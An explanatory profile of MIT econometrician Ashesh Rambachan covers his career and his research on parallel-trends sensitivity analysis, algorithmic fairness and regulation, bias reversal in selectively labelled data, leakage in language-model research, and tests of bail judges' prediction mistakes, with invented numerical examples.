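# Ashesh Rambachan: econometrician of algorithms, fairness and AI evaluation

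## Career, collaborators and approach to evidence

Ashesh Rambachan is an economist at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology (MIT). He specializes in econometrics, the branch of economics that develops statistical methods for learning from data, especially about cause and effect. He works on methods for measuring the effects of policies, algorithms that guide decisions about people (such as who gets bail or a loan), and tests of what AI models have learned from their training data. He wrote seven of his eight published or forthcoming journal articles with coauthors.

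Econometricians and researchers who study AI models face a similar problem, since several explanations can fit the same data. A court's records show whom a judge released and which of those people came back for trial, but not what the people in jail would have done if released. Similarly, researchers can see which test questions a language model got right, but need further work to find out whether it has learned the rules that produce the answers or only something that agrees with them on that test. Rambachan stresses where data come from. "Understanding how data are generated can help us understand bias," he said in MIT's *A data-driven approach to making better choices* (2024), an article about his teaching. He also pointed out that the data behind algorithms often come from people, who make biased and mistaken choices with or without an algorithm.

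### Posts and honours

According to his May 2026 CV (Rambachan, 2026), Rambachan graduated summa cum laude in economics from Princeton in 2017, received his doctorate from Harvard in 2022, and then spent a year as a postdoctoral researcher at Microsoft Research New England. He became an assistant professor at MIT in 2023. MIT Economics (2023) welcomed four economists that autumn, including Rambachan and Isaiah Andrews, an econometrician with whom he has since published. Since 2025 he has held the Silverman (1968) Family Career Development chair, and he was a visiting fellow at the Stanford Institute for Economic Policy Research in 2025–26.

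A graduate fellowship from the US National Science Foundation (NSF) funded part of his doctorate from 2017 to 2020. In 2022 he won the David A. Wells Prize for the best dissertation in economics and a place on the Review of Economic Studies tour, on which a few new PhDs present their work at European universities. In 2024 a paper he wrote with four others on testing AI models won a spotlight award at the machine-learning conference NeurIPS. He holds an NSF grant for 2025–28 titled "Comparing Decision Makers: Theory and Implications for AI".

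Rambachan's most recent listed honour is a 2026 honourable mention from Moonshots, a competition for ambitious AI research. According to Laude Institute's *Announcing Moonshots // ONE* (2026), the organiser received 125 proposals, picked eight winners to compete for a $10 million laboratory, and gave $100,000 to each of 13 honourable mentions.

### Co-authors and teaching

Rambachan's most frequent co-author is Sendhil Mullainathan, a behavioural economist with posts in economics and computer science at MIT. Rambachan's CV lists a dozen papers and chapters they wrote together, including one still in progress. The earliest, from 2018, is a short paper on algorithmic fairness with the economist Jens Ludwig of the University of Chicago and the computer scientist Jon Kleinberg of Cornell. The same four later wrote about how to regulate algorithms. By then, Ludwig and Mullainathan had already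 studied bail decisions in New York City, in work from 2017. Simison (2025) describes that work in *The AI Economist*, in a profile of Mullainathan.

Other co-authors each work with Rambachan on one strand of his research. Keyon Vafa, a machine-learning researcher, works with him on experiments on AI models, and their three papers with Mullainathan appeared at machine-learning conferences in 2024 and 2025. Amanda Coston works with him on algorithms that learn from incomplete records. They co-wrote a paper on fairness in 2021 and another on missing information, forthcoming in 2026. Jonathan Roth, an econometrician at Brown University, works with him mostly on statistical methods, although the two also wrote a theoretical paper on what happens when an algorithm learns from a biased decision-maker.

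In spring 2024 Rambachan and Mullainathan first taught a graduate course at MIT called Algorithms and Behavioral Science, and Rambachan has also taught undergraduates a course on algorithmic and human decision-making. Jimmy Lin, a doctoral student in the first class, told MIT that the two opened with the provocative claim that neither behavioural science nor AI research has a future without the other. Lin was sceptical at first but says the semester changed his mind.

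Since 2026 Rambachan has also belonged to the Bike Shop at MIT, an initiative that Mullainathan leads and that takes its name from the idea of computers as "bicycles for the mind". The two also work together on a project about mathematics pupils in India. When Simison wrote in late 2025, they and collaborators in India were collecting thousands of examples of homework, and they planned to use AI to work out where pupils go wrong so that teachers could help. "Teachers don't understand what students don't understand," Rambachan told Simison. Misunderstandings are hard to infer from homework because several different ones can lead to the same wrong answer.

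### Identification, through a bail example

The problem that econometricians call selective labels recurs throughout Rambachan's work. It arises when outcomes are visible only for people who received a certain decision. Suppose a judge sees 1,000 defendants, releases 700 and keeps 300 in jail until trial. Of the 700, 140 (20 percent) fail to return to court. The county now wants a predictive algorithm, a rule fitted to past data that estimates how likely an outcome is for a new case. To build or evaluate one, it would help to know how many of all 1,000 would have failed to return if the judge had released everybody, but nobody knows this for the 300 in jail.

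Identification concerns whether the available data and assumptions are enough to determine a quantity. Here the data alone are not enough. The overall rate is 14 percent if none of the 300 jailed defendants would have absconded, and 44 percent if all of them would have. Unlike statistical noise, which shrinks as the sample grows, this range would be just as wide with a hundred times as many cases, because its width is the share of defendants in jail.

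A researcher could assume that the jailed defendants would have behaved like released defendants with similar records. Since the records don't distinguish between the defendants here, that gives an estimate of 20 percent. But the judge also saw and heard things in court that aren't in the data, perhaps a brother vouching for the defendant or an evasive answer. If these unrecorded facts affect both the judge's decision and whether the defendant returns to court, the researcher faces unobserved confounding. The 20 percent estimate could then be well off, and the researcher couldn't tell from the data.

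Partial identification means reporting the range of values that the data and stated assumptions allow, rather than a single number. With no assumptions, the range here is 14 to 44 percent. Assuming that the people judges jail are on average at least as risky as those they release raises the bottom to 20 percent. Also assuming that the jailed are at most twice as risky lowers the top to 26 percent. Each narrowing depends on an assumption that readers can examine and reject. Rambachan's studies of judges and lenders use ranges of this kind.

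### Parallel trends

He and Roth applied the same reasoning to one of the most common research designs in economics. *A More Credible Approach to Parallel Trends* (2023) addresses a problem that most users of the design know about but few had a good way to handle. Roth used an earlier version, *An Honest Approach to Parallel Trends* (2019), as his job market paper, the research a new PhD presents when applying for academic posts.

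The design is difference-in-differences, and a French tax cut shows how it works. In July 2009 France lowered value-added tax on sit-down restaurants from 19.6 to 5.5 percent. To estimate the effect on restaurants' profits, the economists Youssef Benzarti and Dorian Carloni took the change in those profits and subtracted the change over the same period for other service firms, which the cut did not apply to. The difference is the effect of the tax cut only if the two groups' profits would have changed by the same amount without it, which is called the parallel trends assumption. Nobody can check this assumption directly, because French restaurants in 2010 can't be observed under the old tax.

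Researchers usually look at the years before the policy and, if the two groups moved together then, accept the assumption as sound. Rambachan and Roth, drawing partly on Roth's earlier work, identify two problems with this practice. First, when the estimates are noisy, a test can easily miss a difference in trends that is large enough to matter. Second, keeping only the studies that pass the test distorts the statistics of those that remain. If the bias from unequal trends is as large as one standard error of the estimate, a conventional 95 percent confidence interval contains the true value only 83 percent of the time. At two standard errors, this falls to 48 percent.

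Their alternative begins with a decomposition. In every period,

estimate = effect of the policy + difference in trends.

The policy has no effect before it begins (provided that nobody reacts in advance), so the estimates for those years measure only the difference in trends. Afterwards, the estimates are the sum of the policy's effect and the difference in trends, and separating the two requires an assumption. Researchers usually assume that the difference in trends is zero. Rambachan and Roth let it differ from zero, within limits that the researcher bases on what happened before the policy. In one version, the difference in trends may change from one period to the next by at most M times the largest such change before the policy, where the researcher chooses M.

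In an invented example with no sampling error, the estimated effect in the first period after a policy is 2, and the largest violation of parallel trends between consecutive earlier periods is 0.5. If the violation after the policy is at most M times that large, the true effect lies in the range 2 ± 0.5M. At M = 0, the usual assumption of parallel trends, the effect is exactly 2. At M = 1, which allows a violation as large as the largest earlier one, it lies between 1.5 and 2.5. The range reaches zero at M = 4, the "breakdown" value, beyond which the data no longer rule out that the policy had no effect.

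The range widens in later periods because the groups have had longer to drift apart. In the second period it is twice as wide as in the first, so the range around an estimate of 2 would already reach zero at M = 2.

Much of the paper's technical work goes into confidence intervals that account for both sampling error in the estimates and the unknown trend. This is its largest advance over its main predecessor, a 2018 study of gun laws by Charles Manski and John Pepper, which used the largest earlier violation to set such bounds but had no method for noisy estimates. Rambachan and Roth released their method as a software package, HonestDiD.

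In the working version of the paper, Rambachan and Roth (2022) return to the French restaurants. The usual check fails there because restaurants and other service firms had already diverged between 2006 and 2007. Still, at M = 1 the interval for the effect on profits in 2009 runs from 0.07 to 0.31 on a logarithmic scale, a rise of roughly 7 to 36 percent. That interval includes zero once M reaches about 2. For the average effect over all four years after the cut, the interval already includes zero at M = 1. So there is decent evidence of a gain in the first year but much weaker evidence of a lasting one. Even the first-year result calls for caution because 2009 was a year of deep recession in France, and Rambachan and Roth concede that restaurants may have diverged from other firms by more than in the calmer years before.

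Data on profits can't settle which M is reasonable. Rambachan and Roth suggest M = 1 as a natural benchmark when there are about as many periods before the policy as after it, and otherwise say the choice should rest on knowledge of the case. Measuring against the past is also awkward because small violations before a policy don't guarantee small ones after it. If the largest earlier violation in the invented example had been 0.1 instead of 0.5, the breakdown value would have been 20, which would have made the result sound very secure.

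A different limit makes more sense when the worry is a slow drift rather than a sudden shock. Rambachan and Roth's second application concerns American laws that required school districts to bargain with teachers' unions, and the later employment of people who were students at the time. They cap how much the slope of the difference in trends can change from one period to the next. For women, the conventional estimate 15 years on is negative, and its confidence interval excludes zero. But women's employment in the affected states had been in relative decline before the laws, and if that decline is assumed to have continued in a straight line, the estimate turns positive. The confidence interval then includes zero once the slope is allowed to change by about 0.01 percentage points per period. They calculate that a change in teacher quality of one-fortieth of a standard deviation would have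 that effect on employment, so a finding that depends on ruling out such a small change is fragile.

Roth has since tried another way of handling the choice. *(Empirical) Bayes Approaches to Parallel Trends* (Kwon and Roth, 2024) replaces the hard limit with a probability distribution over possible violations, which the researcher either states in advance or estimates from the earlier periods. This again gives the researcher a best estimate as well as a range, but it requires more assumptions, including how the years after a policy relate to the years before.

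Rambachan's other econometric papers cover experiments that follow the same units over time (with Iavor Bojinov and Neil Shephard), the causal meaning of standard time-series estimates (with Shephard), uncertainty in studies without deliberate randomisation (with Roth), economic models that are wrong in some respect (with Andrews, Nano Barahona, Matthew Gentzkow and Jesse Shapiro), and programme evaluation using satellite data (with Rahul Singh and Davide Viviano).

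## Formal arguments about fairness, regulation and research with AI

### Whether a predictor should know the group

Kleinberg, Ludwig and colleagues (2018) argue in *Algorithmic Fairness* that a college that ranks applicants with a predictive algorithm can do harm by withholding their race from it, even if the aim is to avoid discrimination. They think equity concerns should change how the college uses its predictions but not how it makes them.

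In an invented example, a test score of 70 means a 70 percent chance of graduating in group A and an 80 percent chance in group B, perhaps because B's pupils went to worse schools and reached the same score with less help. If 70 percent of the applicants with this score belong to A, a predictor that doesn't use group membership gives them all a 73 percent chance (0.7 × 70 + 0.3 × 80). That overstates A's chances by three percentage points and understates B's by seven.

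Now suppose a score of 75 means a 75 percent chance of graduating in group A and an 85 percent chance in group B, with the same mix of applicants, so that the blind predictor gives 78 percent. The college must fill its last place with either an A applicant who scored 75 or a B applicant who scored 70. The blind predictor ranks the A applicant higher, 78 percent to 73, although the B applicant is more likely to graduate, 80 percent to 75. If the college follows the blind predictor, group B loses a place and the college admits the applicant less likely to graduate. Kleinberg and colleagues' empirical example also concerns college admissions, and they found that including variables such as race can increase both equity and efficiency.

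Rambachan, Kleinberg and colleagues (2020), in *An Economic Approach to Regulating Algorithms*, turn the argument into a formal model. A planner with a fixed number of places gives each group's successes a weight, and admits applicants in order of

weight of the group × predicted chance of success.

If A's weight is 1 and B's is 1.25, a bar of 75 percent for A corresponds to a bar of 60 percent for B. The planner applies the weights only after the prediction, so however much she cares about B, she wants the most accurate predictions she can get, and throwing away information about the group can't help her. Computer scientists have more often defined fairness as a property of the predictor and imposed it during training. Rambachan and colleagues object that several popular definitions can't all hold at once, and that a predictor can satisfy one of them and still lead to unequal outcomes.

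The invented example favors the argument against blinding, because the same score predicts a higher chance of success in B than in A. If a score of 70 meant only a 60 percent chance in B, a blind predictor would overstate B's chances and B would benefit. The planner in the model still wouldn't need blinding, because she can help B more precisely by lowering B's bar and admitting the B applicants most likely to succeed. But this assumes that she may set different bars for different groups. Rambachan and Roth (2019) note in *Bias In, Bias Out?* that the law may forbid an algorithm even to use race as an input. Where the law also forbids separate bars, blinding could be one of the few ways left to help B, and the model's result no longer settles whether to use it.

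Training data can also measure the wrong thing. An employer who wants productive workers may have only performance reviews by managers who underrate some groups. Rambachan and colleagues argue that biased reviews are still worth using if they carry any information about productivity. They say the employer should predict the reviews as accurately as possible, then correct the predictions for what she believes about the managers' bias.

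That is sound, but she can't learn from the data how large the correction should be. She has to assume a size, and if she is wrong, the decisions will be too. Rambachan and colleagues cite a health-care algorithm, studied by Ziad Obermeyer, Mullainathan and others, that produced large racial disparities because it predicted the cost of patients' care instead of their health. They assume that everyone agrees on which outcome matters, and leave disagreement about it to future work.

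### Disclosure and private firms

The planner in this model wants a fair result, but many algorithms belong to private firms, some of which may want to discriminate. Rambachan and colleagues also model a regulator who oversees a market of employers, some of whom undervalue good work by a disadvantaged group. The regulator can decide which characteristics of applicants firms may use, but she can't tell them whom to hire.

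Without algorithms, the regulator faces a dilemma because she knows neither which firms discriminate nor which characteristics predict good work. If she bans only the use of group membership, a discriminating firm can screen on postcodes or hobbies, even if it believes they have nothing to do with the job. If she bans those as well, firms that don't discriminate may lose useful information. In the model, any single list of permitted characteristics lets some firms discriminate whenever discriminatory preferences are strong enough to change how firms rank applicants.

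Algorithms help a regulator reduce discrimination if firms must disclose everything about them, including the training data, the training procedure and the rule that turns predictions into decisions. The regulator can then check whether a characteristic such as postcode predicts performance. She lets firms use any characteristic that does, but bars them from using group membership itself in their decisions. Firms that face the same prediction problem then rank applicants identically, whether or not they would like to discriminate, and discrimination in the formal model falls to zero. If firms disclose only the decision rule, the regulator can do no better than she could without algorithms, because she can see that a firm uses postcodes but not whether it has a good reason to.

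Disclosure is useful because it lets the regulator tailor limits to each firm's problem, whereas a blanket ban on inputs has to be either too loose or too strict. But disclosure alone doesn't guarantee zero discrimination, because a firm that can't see group membership can still mark down applicants whose other traits are common in the group it dislikes. The result of zero discrimination therefore also depends on the assumption that those traits predict worse performance, so that marking down applicants who have them doesn't change the ranking.

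A discriminating firm's ranking can depend on the disadvantaged group's share of each kind of applicant. Suppose that applicants with a diploma have an 80 percent chance of doing well and those without one have a 60 percent chance, and that the firm counts the disadvantaged group's successes at half their value. If that group makes up 20 percent of applicants with diplomas and 50 percent of those without, the firm scores diploma holders at 72 and the others at 45. It ranks diploma holders first, as a firm that did not discriminate would. If the group instead made up 90 percent of applicants with diplomas and 10 percent of those without, the scores would be 44 and 57, and the firm would rank diploma holders second even though they are more likely to do well.

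The model also assumes that two applicants alike in every relevant way have the same prospects, whatever their group. This excludes cases where the same test score means different prospects in different groups, such as 70 percent in group A and 80 percent in group B. The argument for disclosure therefore doesn't cover the kind of case that best motivates the argument against blinding.

The study also assumes an unusually capable regulator. She sees each firm's actual rule instead of a sample of its decisions, learns without error what predicts performance, and agrees with firms about what makes a good employee. Her only aim is to stop discrimination, so she does not pursue other goals such as affirmative action. Firms comply in good faith. Rambachan and colleagues acknowledge that these assumptions are restrictive. Rambachan still listed the study as a working paper in May 2026.

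Real audits will be weaker than the one in the 2020 model, which reveals everything at once. *Unpacking the Black Box* (2021) offers some reassurance from lending. Complex models that a regulator oversaw with explanation tools suited to the context did better than simple, fully transparent ones, by the standards of both the lender and the regulator. In *Regulating Algorithms*, Gillis, Nelson and Spiess (2025) distinguish the stage of an algorithm's development that a rule targets from the stage at which compliance is checked. They see promise in rules aimed at the middle of the process, which avoid the rigidity of rules set in advance and the bluntness of rules applied afterwards. The 2020 model avoids both questions by assuming a complete audit, but a disclosure law would have to settle them.

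### Bias reversal

Rambachan and colleagues assume throughout that the training data are a random sample of the population. Police records aren't, because officers learn what people are carrying only when they search them, which is the selective labels problem again. Rambachan and Roth show that, for a common kind of prediction, the more biased the officers are against a group, the more favourable the algorithm's predictions for that group become. They call this bias reversal. It contradicts what critics of algorithms often call "bias in, bias out", the idea that an algorithm trained on the records of biased people will be biased in the same direction.

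Suppose police stop people who look identical in the records (same age, place and time of day). The officer also sees details that nobody writes down. A third of the people are calm and have a 5 percent chance of carrying contraband, a third are nervous and have a 20 percent chance, and a third have a bulge in a pocket and a 50 percent chance. The average chance is 25 percent for both Black and white pedestrians.

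Suppose officers search white pedestrians only if the chance of finding contraband is at least 40 percent. They therefore search only those with a bulge, and find contraband half the time. Their threshold for Black pedestrians is 10 percent, so they also search those who are nervous, and their hit rate drops to 35 percent. An algorithm trained on the results of these searches has no data on behaviour, so it predicts a risk of 50 percent for every white pedestrian of this description and 35 percent for every Black one. Both predictions are too high because officers pick out the riskier people, but the error is smaller for the group they search more freely. If they searched every Black pedestrian, the prediction for that group would be the true 25 percent.

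What the algorithm learns to predict makes all the difference. With the same officers and the same pedestrians, the predictions are:

| What the algorithm predicts | Training data | White | Black |
|---|---|---|---|
| Whether the person has contraband | People searched | 50% | 35% |
| Whether officers search the person | Everyone stopped | 33% | 67% |
| Whether officers search and find contraband | Everyone stopped | 17% | 23% |

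In the second row, the algorithm imitates the officers. In the third, it treats everyone they didn't search as carrying nothing, which misses more contraband among white pedestrians than among Black ones. Rambachan and Roth prove that both versions inherit the officers' bias, and they point out that firms commonly train hiring algorithms on past hiring decisions, as in the second row.

The reversal can happen even when the disfavoured group doesn't have more records. A manager who is biased against Black applicants hires fewer of them, but those he hires have to be better, so an algorithm trained on his staff's performance will rate Black applicants more highly. By the same logic, if a college lowers its admission standard for a group to help them, an algorithm trained on its students' results may rate that group lower.

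Rambachan and Roth's reversal requires three conditions: selective labels, officers who apply a lower bar to one group, and information that officers use but the data lack. Under some technical conditions, it still holds when officers make random errors of judgement. But it assumes that officers record the results of searches honestly, so it doesn't cover police who plant evidence on Black pedestrians or overlook it on white ones. If the algorithm can't use race, the reversal still holds when race can be predicted perfectly from the other data. Otherwise, the officers' bias can make the algorithm treat the group either more or less favourably. Rambachan and Roth claim only that the algorithm treats the group more favourably than it would if the officers had been less biased, not that it is fair.

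They illustrate the result with New York's stop-and-frisk programme, using data on more than 4 million stops and 350,000 searches between 2008 and 2013. They kept the searches of Black and non-Hispanic white pedestrians and split them into two parts. With the first part, they estimated the chance of finding contraband from everything on record, including the officer's stated reason for the stop. In the second part, they "undid" the searches with the lowest estimated chances, using a different cut-off for each race. They varied the cut-offs so that half of the searches always remained but the Black share of them ranged from 80 to 95 percent. Then they trained new algorithms on the remaining searches, without the officers' stated reasons.

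As the simulated bias grew, the algorithm that predicted contraband among people searched placed fewer Black pedestrians in the riskier half. The algorithms trained on the other two targets placed more of them there. This confirms that the effect can appear in realistic data of limited size, even though the theorems assume unlimited data. But Rambachan and Roth created the bias themselves by deleting searches from records of people whom real officers had already chosen to search. The exercise therefore can't show how biased New York's police were or what an algorithm trained on the unaltered records would have done.

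### Language models as research instruments

The source of training data matters just as much when economists use AI in their own research. In *Large Language Models*, Ludwig, Mullainathan and Rambachan (2024) ask when a researcher can trust a language model's output without knowing how the model works. They distinguish between using a model to predict an outcome from text, such as a share price from a headline, and using it to measure something in the text, such as whether the headline is good news.

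For prediction, the condition is no leakage, meaning that the model's training data doesn't overlap with the researcher's test sample. A model trained on the test documents, or on later accounts of what happened, can recall the answer instead of predicting it. More precisely, the test score is misleading if the researcher's documents are more likely than other relevant ones to have been in the training data, and if their inclusion affects how well the model does on them.

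Ludwig and colleagues gave OpenAI's GPT-4o the descriptions of 10,000 bills introduced in Congress between 1973 and 2016 and asked whether each had passed. The model was right 91.2 percent of the time for the House and 92.5 percent for the Senate. They attribute this to leakage, but the accuracy alone is weak evidence, because so few bills pass that answering "no" every time would have scored 92.6 and 94 percent.

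Their better evidence comes from showing the model the first half of each description and asking for the rest. It reproduced 344 of them word for word, and still reproduced 330 when told to ignore anything after the bill's date. With financial headlines from 2019, a similar instruction raised the number of exact matches from 60 to 73. A few matches might be lucky guesses at formulaic wording. Luck can't explain a finding they cite from Suproteem Sarkar and Keyon Vafa, who asked a language model to predict companies' risks from earnings calls in autumn 2019. It mentioned Covid-19 in more than a quarter of cases.

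The safest remedy is to use a model with published, fixed weights and test it only on documents that appeared after the weights were published. Confidential documents also work if they have never been public. A researcher can also draw a random sample from a known collection, because the draw doesn't depend on what the model has read. The score then accurately measures the model's performance on that collection, including any texts it has memorised, but may not hold for documents written next year.

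For measurement, Ludwig and colleagues recommend that researchers label a small random sample by hand and use this "validation data" to correct the model's errors. Without this correction, even a highly accurate model can distort a result if its few errors fall mostly on one side of a comparison.

Suppose a researcher wants to know whether Democrats sponsor more health bills than Republicans, and a language model labels 12 percent of Democratic and 8 percent of Republican bills as health bills, a gap of 4 points. Hand labels on a random sample show that the model overstates the Democratic share by 3 points and the Republican share by 1. Two of the 4 points are therefore the model's error, and the corrected gap is 2. In general,

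corrected estimate = estimate from the model's labels − the part due to its errors,

where the researcher estimates the last term from the hand-labelled sample.

Ludwig and colleagues tested this on bills that trained human annotators had already sorted into policy areas. They repeatedly drew 5,000 bills, revealed the human labels for only 250, and tried four OpenAI models with various prompts. Estimates from the models' labels alone were often badly biased, while the corrected ones were reliably close to the truth. The corrected estimates were also more precise on average than estimates from the 250 human labels alone. Samples of 125 labels gave similar results.

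Without hand labels, a researcher could pick the model and prompt that give the answer she wants. Ludwig and colleagues used five models and nine prompts to label financial headlines as good or bad news, then related the labels to share returns. The choice of model and prompt changed the size of the estimated relationship and sometimes its direction. Newer models may well make fewer mistakes, but without something to check them against, nobody can tell how many they make or whether the mistakes are correlated with party or share price. For the same reason, Ludwig and colleagues advise researchers who use language models in place of human subjects to recruit at least some real people.

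### Finding what a theory can't explain

Mullainathan and Rambachan (2024), in *From Predictive Algorithms to Automatic Generation of Anomalies*, give AI a more ambitious job. Economic theories have often advanced through anomalies, small examples that a theory can't explain however one adjusts it. The best known is the economist Maurice Allais's challenge of 1953 to expected utility theory, which holds that people choose the gamble with the highest average utility. He described two choices:

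- $1 million for certain, or an 89 percent chance of $1 million, a 10 percent chance of $5 million and a 1 percent chance of nothing
- an 11 percent chance of $1 million, or a 10 percent chance of $5 million

Many people take the certain $1 million in the first choice and the chance of $5 million in the second. If getting nothing has a utility of zero, the first preference implies that 0.11 × the utility of $1 million exceeds 0.10 × the utility of $5 million. The second implies the reverse, so no assignment of utilities to money can fit both preferences.

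Allais found his example by intuition, whereas Mullainathan and Rambachan use a neural network that they trained to predict people's choices on nearly 10,000 pairs of lotteries. They then run two procedures with opposing goals. One selects a small set of lottery choices, and the other searches for the version of expected utility theory that best fits the network's predictions for that set. The first keeps adjusting the set to make the best fit as bad as possible. If even the best version fails to fit, the set is a candidate anomaly, small enough for a person to study.

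The search rediscovered known anomalies, including ones like Allais's, and produced others that Mullainathan and Rambachan could not find in earlier research. A candidate anomaly shows only that the theory disagrees with the network, and the network could be wrong about people. So they recruited new participants to make some of these choices for real money. The participants violated expected utility theory about as often as people do in the classic examples. Mullainathan and Rambachan call these results preliminary, and lotteries are an easy place to start because they come with a precise theory and plenty of data.

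A year later, Mullainathan and Rambachan (2025) set out a broader programme in *Science in the Age of Algorithms*. They compare AI to electricity, which did little for factories while owners only swapped steam engines for electric motors. The large gains came when owners rearranged the factory floor. They claim that AI will likewise reorganise science, and that it won't need to match human experts in every respect to do so.

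Mullainathan and Rambachan have in mind what they call "patchwork sciences", such as economics, chemistry, medicine and psychology, where researchers keep many partial theories and rely on experience to choose between them. Algorithms could look for the places where each theory fails and learn from past applications which theory works where. More radically, they could store knowledge in forms other than equations, including neural networks that no person can read. Mullainathan and Rambachan contrast this with AlphaFold, Google DeepMind's system for predicting the shapes of proteins. They consider it immensely valuable for applying what biologists know, but say they know of nobody who has drawn a new theory from it.

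In a comment on the chapter, the economists Agrawal, McHale and Oettl call it both an insightful analysis and "a manifesto of sorts", which is a fair description. The lottery study is a working example of the search for failures, but Mullainathan and Rambachan say themselves that the chapter's accounts of how AI might transform research on shopping and mathematics teaching are deliberately speculative. Anomalies are also appealing because a person can look at one and see what is wrong with the theory, which is hard to reconcile with the proposal to store theories in unreadable networks.

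## Studies of judges' and lenders' decisions

### The New York bail study

In 2017 Kleinberg, Ludwig, Mullainathan and two colleagues compared New York City's bail judges with a predictive algorithm trained on past cases. They estimated that if the algorithm had chosen whom to jail, the city could have cut missed court dates by about a quarter without jailing more people, or jailed about 40 percent fewer people without increasing missed court dates.

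These are large gains, but a judge who disagrees with an algorithm isn't necessarily making a mistake. She may have seen something in court that the data lack, or have other aims, such as keeping young people out of jail. In *Identifying Prediction Mistakes in Observational Data*, Rambachan (2024) looks for decisions that neither explanation accounts for. In a working version of the paper, Rambachan (2022) points out that the 2017 study pooled the decisions of many judges. Its implications about their thinking therefore hold only if the judges all have the same aims, apply them the same way to every defendant, and have equally good private information. He tests each judge separately, without making these assumptions.

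### A test for prediction mistakes

Suppose a judge predicts accurately and releases everyone whose risk of missing court is below some threshold. In any group of defendants, the average risk will then be below the threshold among those she releases and above it among those she detains. So the people she releases from one group should never miss court more often than the people she detains from another group would have. This holds even if private information from the courtroom leads her to release one defendant and jail another who looks the same on paper, because she still releases only people whose risk is below the threshold.

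Nobody knows how often the detainees would have missed court, so Rambachan uses the highest rate that the data and his assumptions allow. Suppose that 60 percent of the defendants with long records whom a judge releases miss court, and that at most 56 percent of the detainees with short records would have. The judge has misjudged which group is riskier. She could have reduced missed court dates by detaining some of the defendants with long records and releasing the same number with short records.

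A judge may also apply different thresholds to different people. Arnold, Dobbie and Hull (2022), in *Measuring Racial Discrimination in Bail Decisions*, attribute two-thirds of the gap between white and Black release rates in New York City to the unequal impact of release decisions, and the rest to differences in risk. Some of that unequal impact may be deliberate discrimination, which isn't a prediction mistake. Rambachan therefore compares only defendants who are alike in the characteristics that he lets affect a judge's preferences, such as race and age, so a judge who discriminates deliberately but predicts accurately would pass his test.

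The test can't detect anything if every recorded characteristic may affect a judge's preferences, because some set of thresholds then explains any pattern of decisions. So Rambachan has to assume that some characteristics, such as earlier missed court dates, matter to the judge only as evidence of risk. The test also can't detect anything if the detainees' risk could be as high as 100 percent.

That assumption is the easiest part of the argument to attack. Suppose parents of small children miss more court dates, judges are reluctant to jail them, and the data don't record who has children. A judge might then knowingly release risky defendants, and the test could count this as a mistake. Rambachan and Ludwig (2024), in *Empirical Analysis of Prediction Mistakes in New York City Pretrial Data*, acknowledge that unrecorded family circumstances could cause this problem. They write that a judge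 who fails the test may be predicting badly or may have preferences that their assumption wrongly rules out.

### Limits on the detainees' risk

New York's courts assign bail judges to shifts by rotation, so judges who work in the same courtroom at similar times see similar defendants. Researchers can therefore learn about the defendants whom strict judges detain from what happens to those whom lenient judges release.

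In an invented example, lenient judges release 80 of 100 similar defendants, and 16 of the 80 miss court. If all 100 had been released, between 16 and 36 would have missed court, depending on how many of the 20 detainees did. A stricter judge releases 50 of 100 defendants of the same kind, and 8 of the 50 miss court. At most 28 (36 − 8) of the 50 she detained, or 56 percent, would have missed court.

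Assuming instead that detainees are between one and two times as risky as the people released narrows the overall range from 16–36 percent to 20–24 percent. But this assumption is a guess about how well judges identify risky people, whereas the wider range depends only on the rotation. Rambachan and Ludwig tried both methods, and many judges failed the test either way.

The rotation seems to work roughly as it should. Rambachan found that defendants' characteristics barely predict how lenient a judge they get, although his statistical check failed for young Black defendants.

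### What the New York judges got wrong

The main sample has 569,256 cases from November 2008 to November 2013, heard by 265 judges who released 72 percent of the defendants. Rambachan tested the 25 busiest judges, each of whom heard at least 5,000 cases. The records distinguish so many kinds of defendant that the sample has only about four cases of each. He therefore trained an algorithm on defendants whom the other judges had released, and used it to sort everyone into ten bands by predicted risk. Then he checked whether the people a judge released from the five riskier bands missed court more often than the people she detained from the five safer bands could have if released.

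The algorithm is only moderately accurate. Given two released defendants, one who missed court and one who attended, it ranks the one who missed court as riskier about 69 percent of the time. Poor predictions make the test more likely to overlook judges' mistakes, but they don't make accurate judges fail it.

After a correction for running 25 tests, five to eight of the 25 judges failed, depending on which characteristics could affect their preferences. Without the correction, 12 to 14 failed. Rambachan's headline estimate that at least 20 percent of judges make systematic prediction mistakes uses the lowest corrected count, five of 25. These were the 25 busiest judges, who may not be typical of all 265. The true share among them could be higher, since a judge can pass because there is too little data on her or because the limit on her detainees' risk is too loose.

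New York asked its judges to consider only the risk of a missed court date, but some may also have worried about new crimes. When Rambachan and Ludwig counted a new arrest as equivalent to a missed date, at least 64 percent of the 25 judges failed. The figure was again at least 20 percent when they let judges weigh missed dates, violent crime and other crime separately. So concern about crime doesn't explain the result.

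Each failing judge's largest error involved defendants in the two safest or the two riskiest bands, and most of these errors involved Black defendants. The judges treated people at the two extremes as more alike than they were. Every judge passed in the six middle bands. Rambachan and Ludwig estimated that, by the judges' own standards, the mistakes of the median judge who failed before the correction were as bad as a rise of 10 to 12 percentage points in the share of defendants who are released and miss court.

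### Replacing judges with an algorithm

Rambachan then simulated what would happen if an algorithm replaced the judges who failed. He scored each set of decisions by how many people it released who missed court and how many it jailed who would have attended, and tried a range of relative weights for the two errors. Because nobody knows what the detainees would have done, he compared the judge's worst possible score, given the data, with the algorithm's.

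Replacing these judges with the algorithm only in the two safest and two riskiest bands never worsened the worst case, and improved it by up to 20 percent. Replacing them in every band made it up to 25 percent worse for some weights, all of which count an unnecessary detention as somewhat less serious than a missed court date. Rambachan's explanation is that these judges may know useful things about cases in the middle bands that the algorithm doesn't. Replacing the judges who had passed the test could also worsen outcomes.

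This is an argument for automating some decisions and leaving others to judges, but the evidence for it is weaker than the evidence that judges make mistakes. A better worst-case result doesn't guarantee a better actual result. Rambachan also chose which bands to automate after seeing where judges had erred in the same data, which may make the algorithm look better than it is. New York changed its bail rules substantially in 2019, so the results might differ for recent cases.

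### Equally accurate algorithms

Anyone who hands decisions to an algorithm may have to choose among many that are about equally accurate. Coston, Rambachan and Chouldechova (2021) show in *Characterizing Fairness Over the Set of Good Models Under Selective Labels* that such algorithms can still treat groups quite differently. Their method starts from an existing algorithm, considers all models of a chosen type that are nearly as accurate or better, and searches this "set of good models" for the smallest and largest gaps between groups.

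Most methods for making algorithms fairer require the user to decide how large a gap between groups is acceptable. Coston and colleagues have the user decide how much accuracy to give up, which may be easier for a bank. The method could also help in court. American firms can defend a practice that harms one group more than another by showing that it is a business necessity, which is hard to argue if an equally accurate model has a smaller gap.

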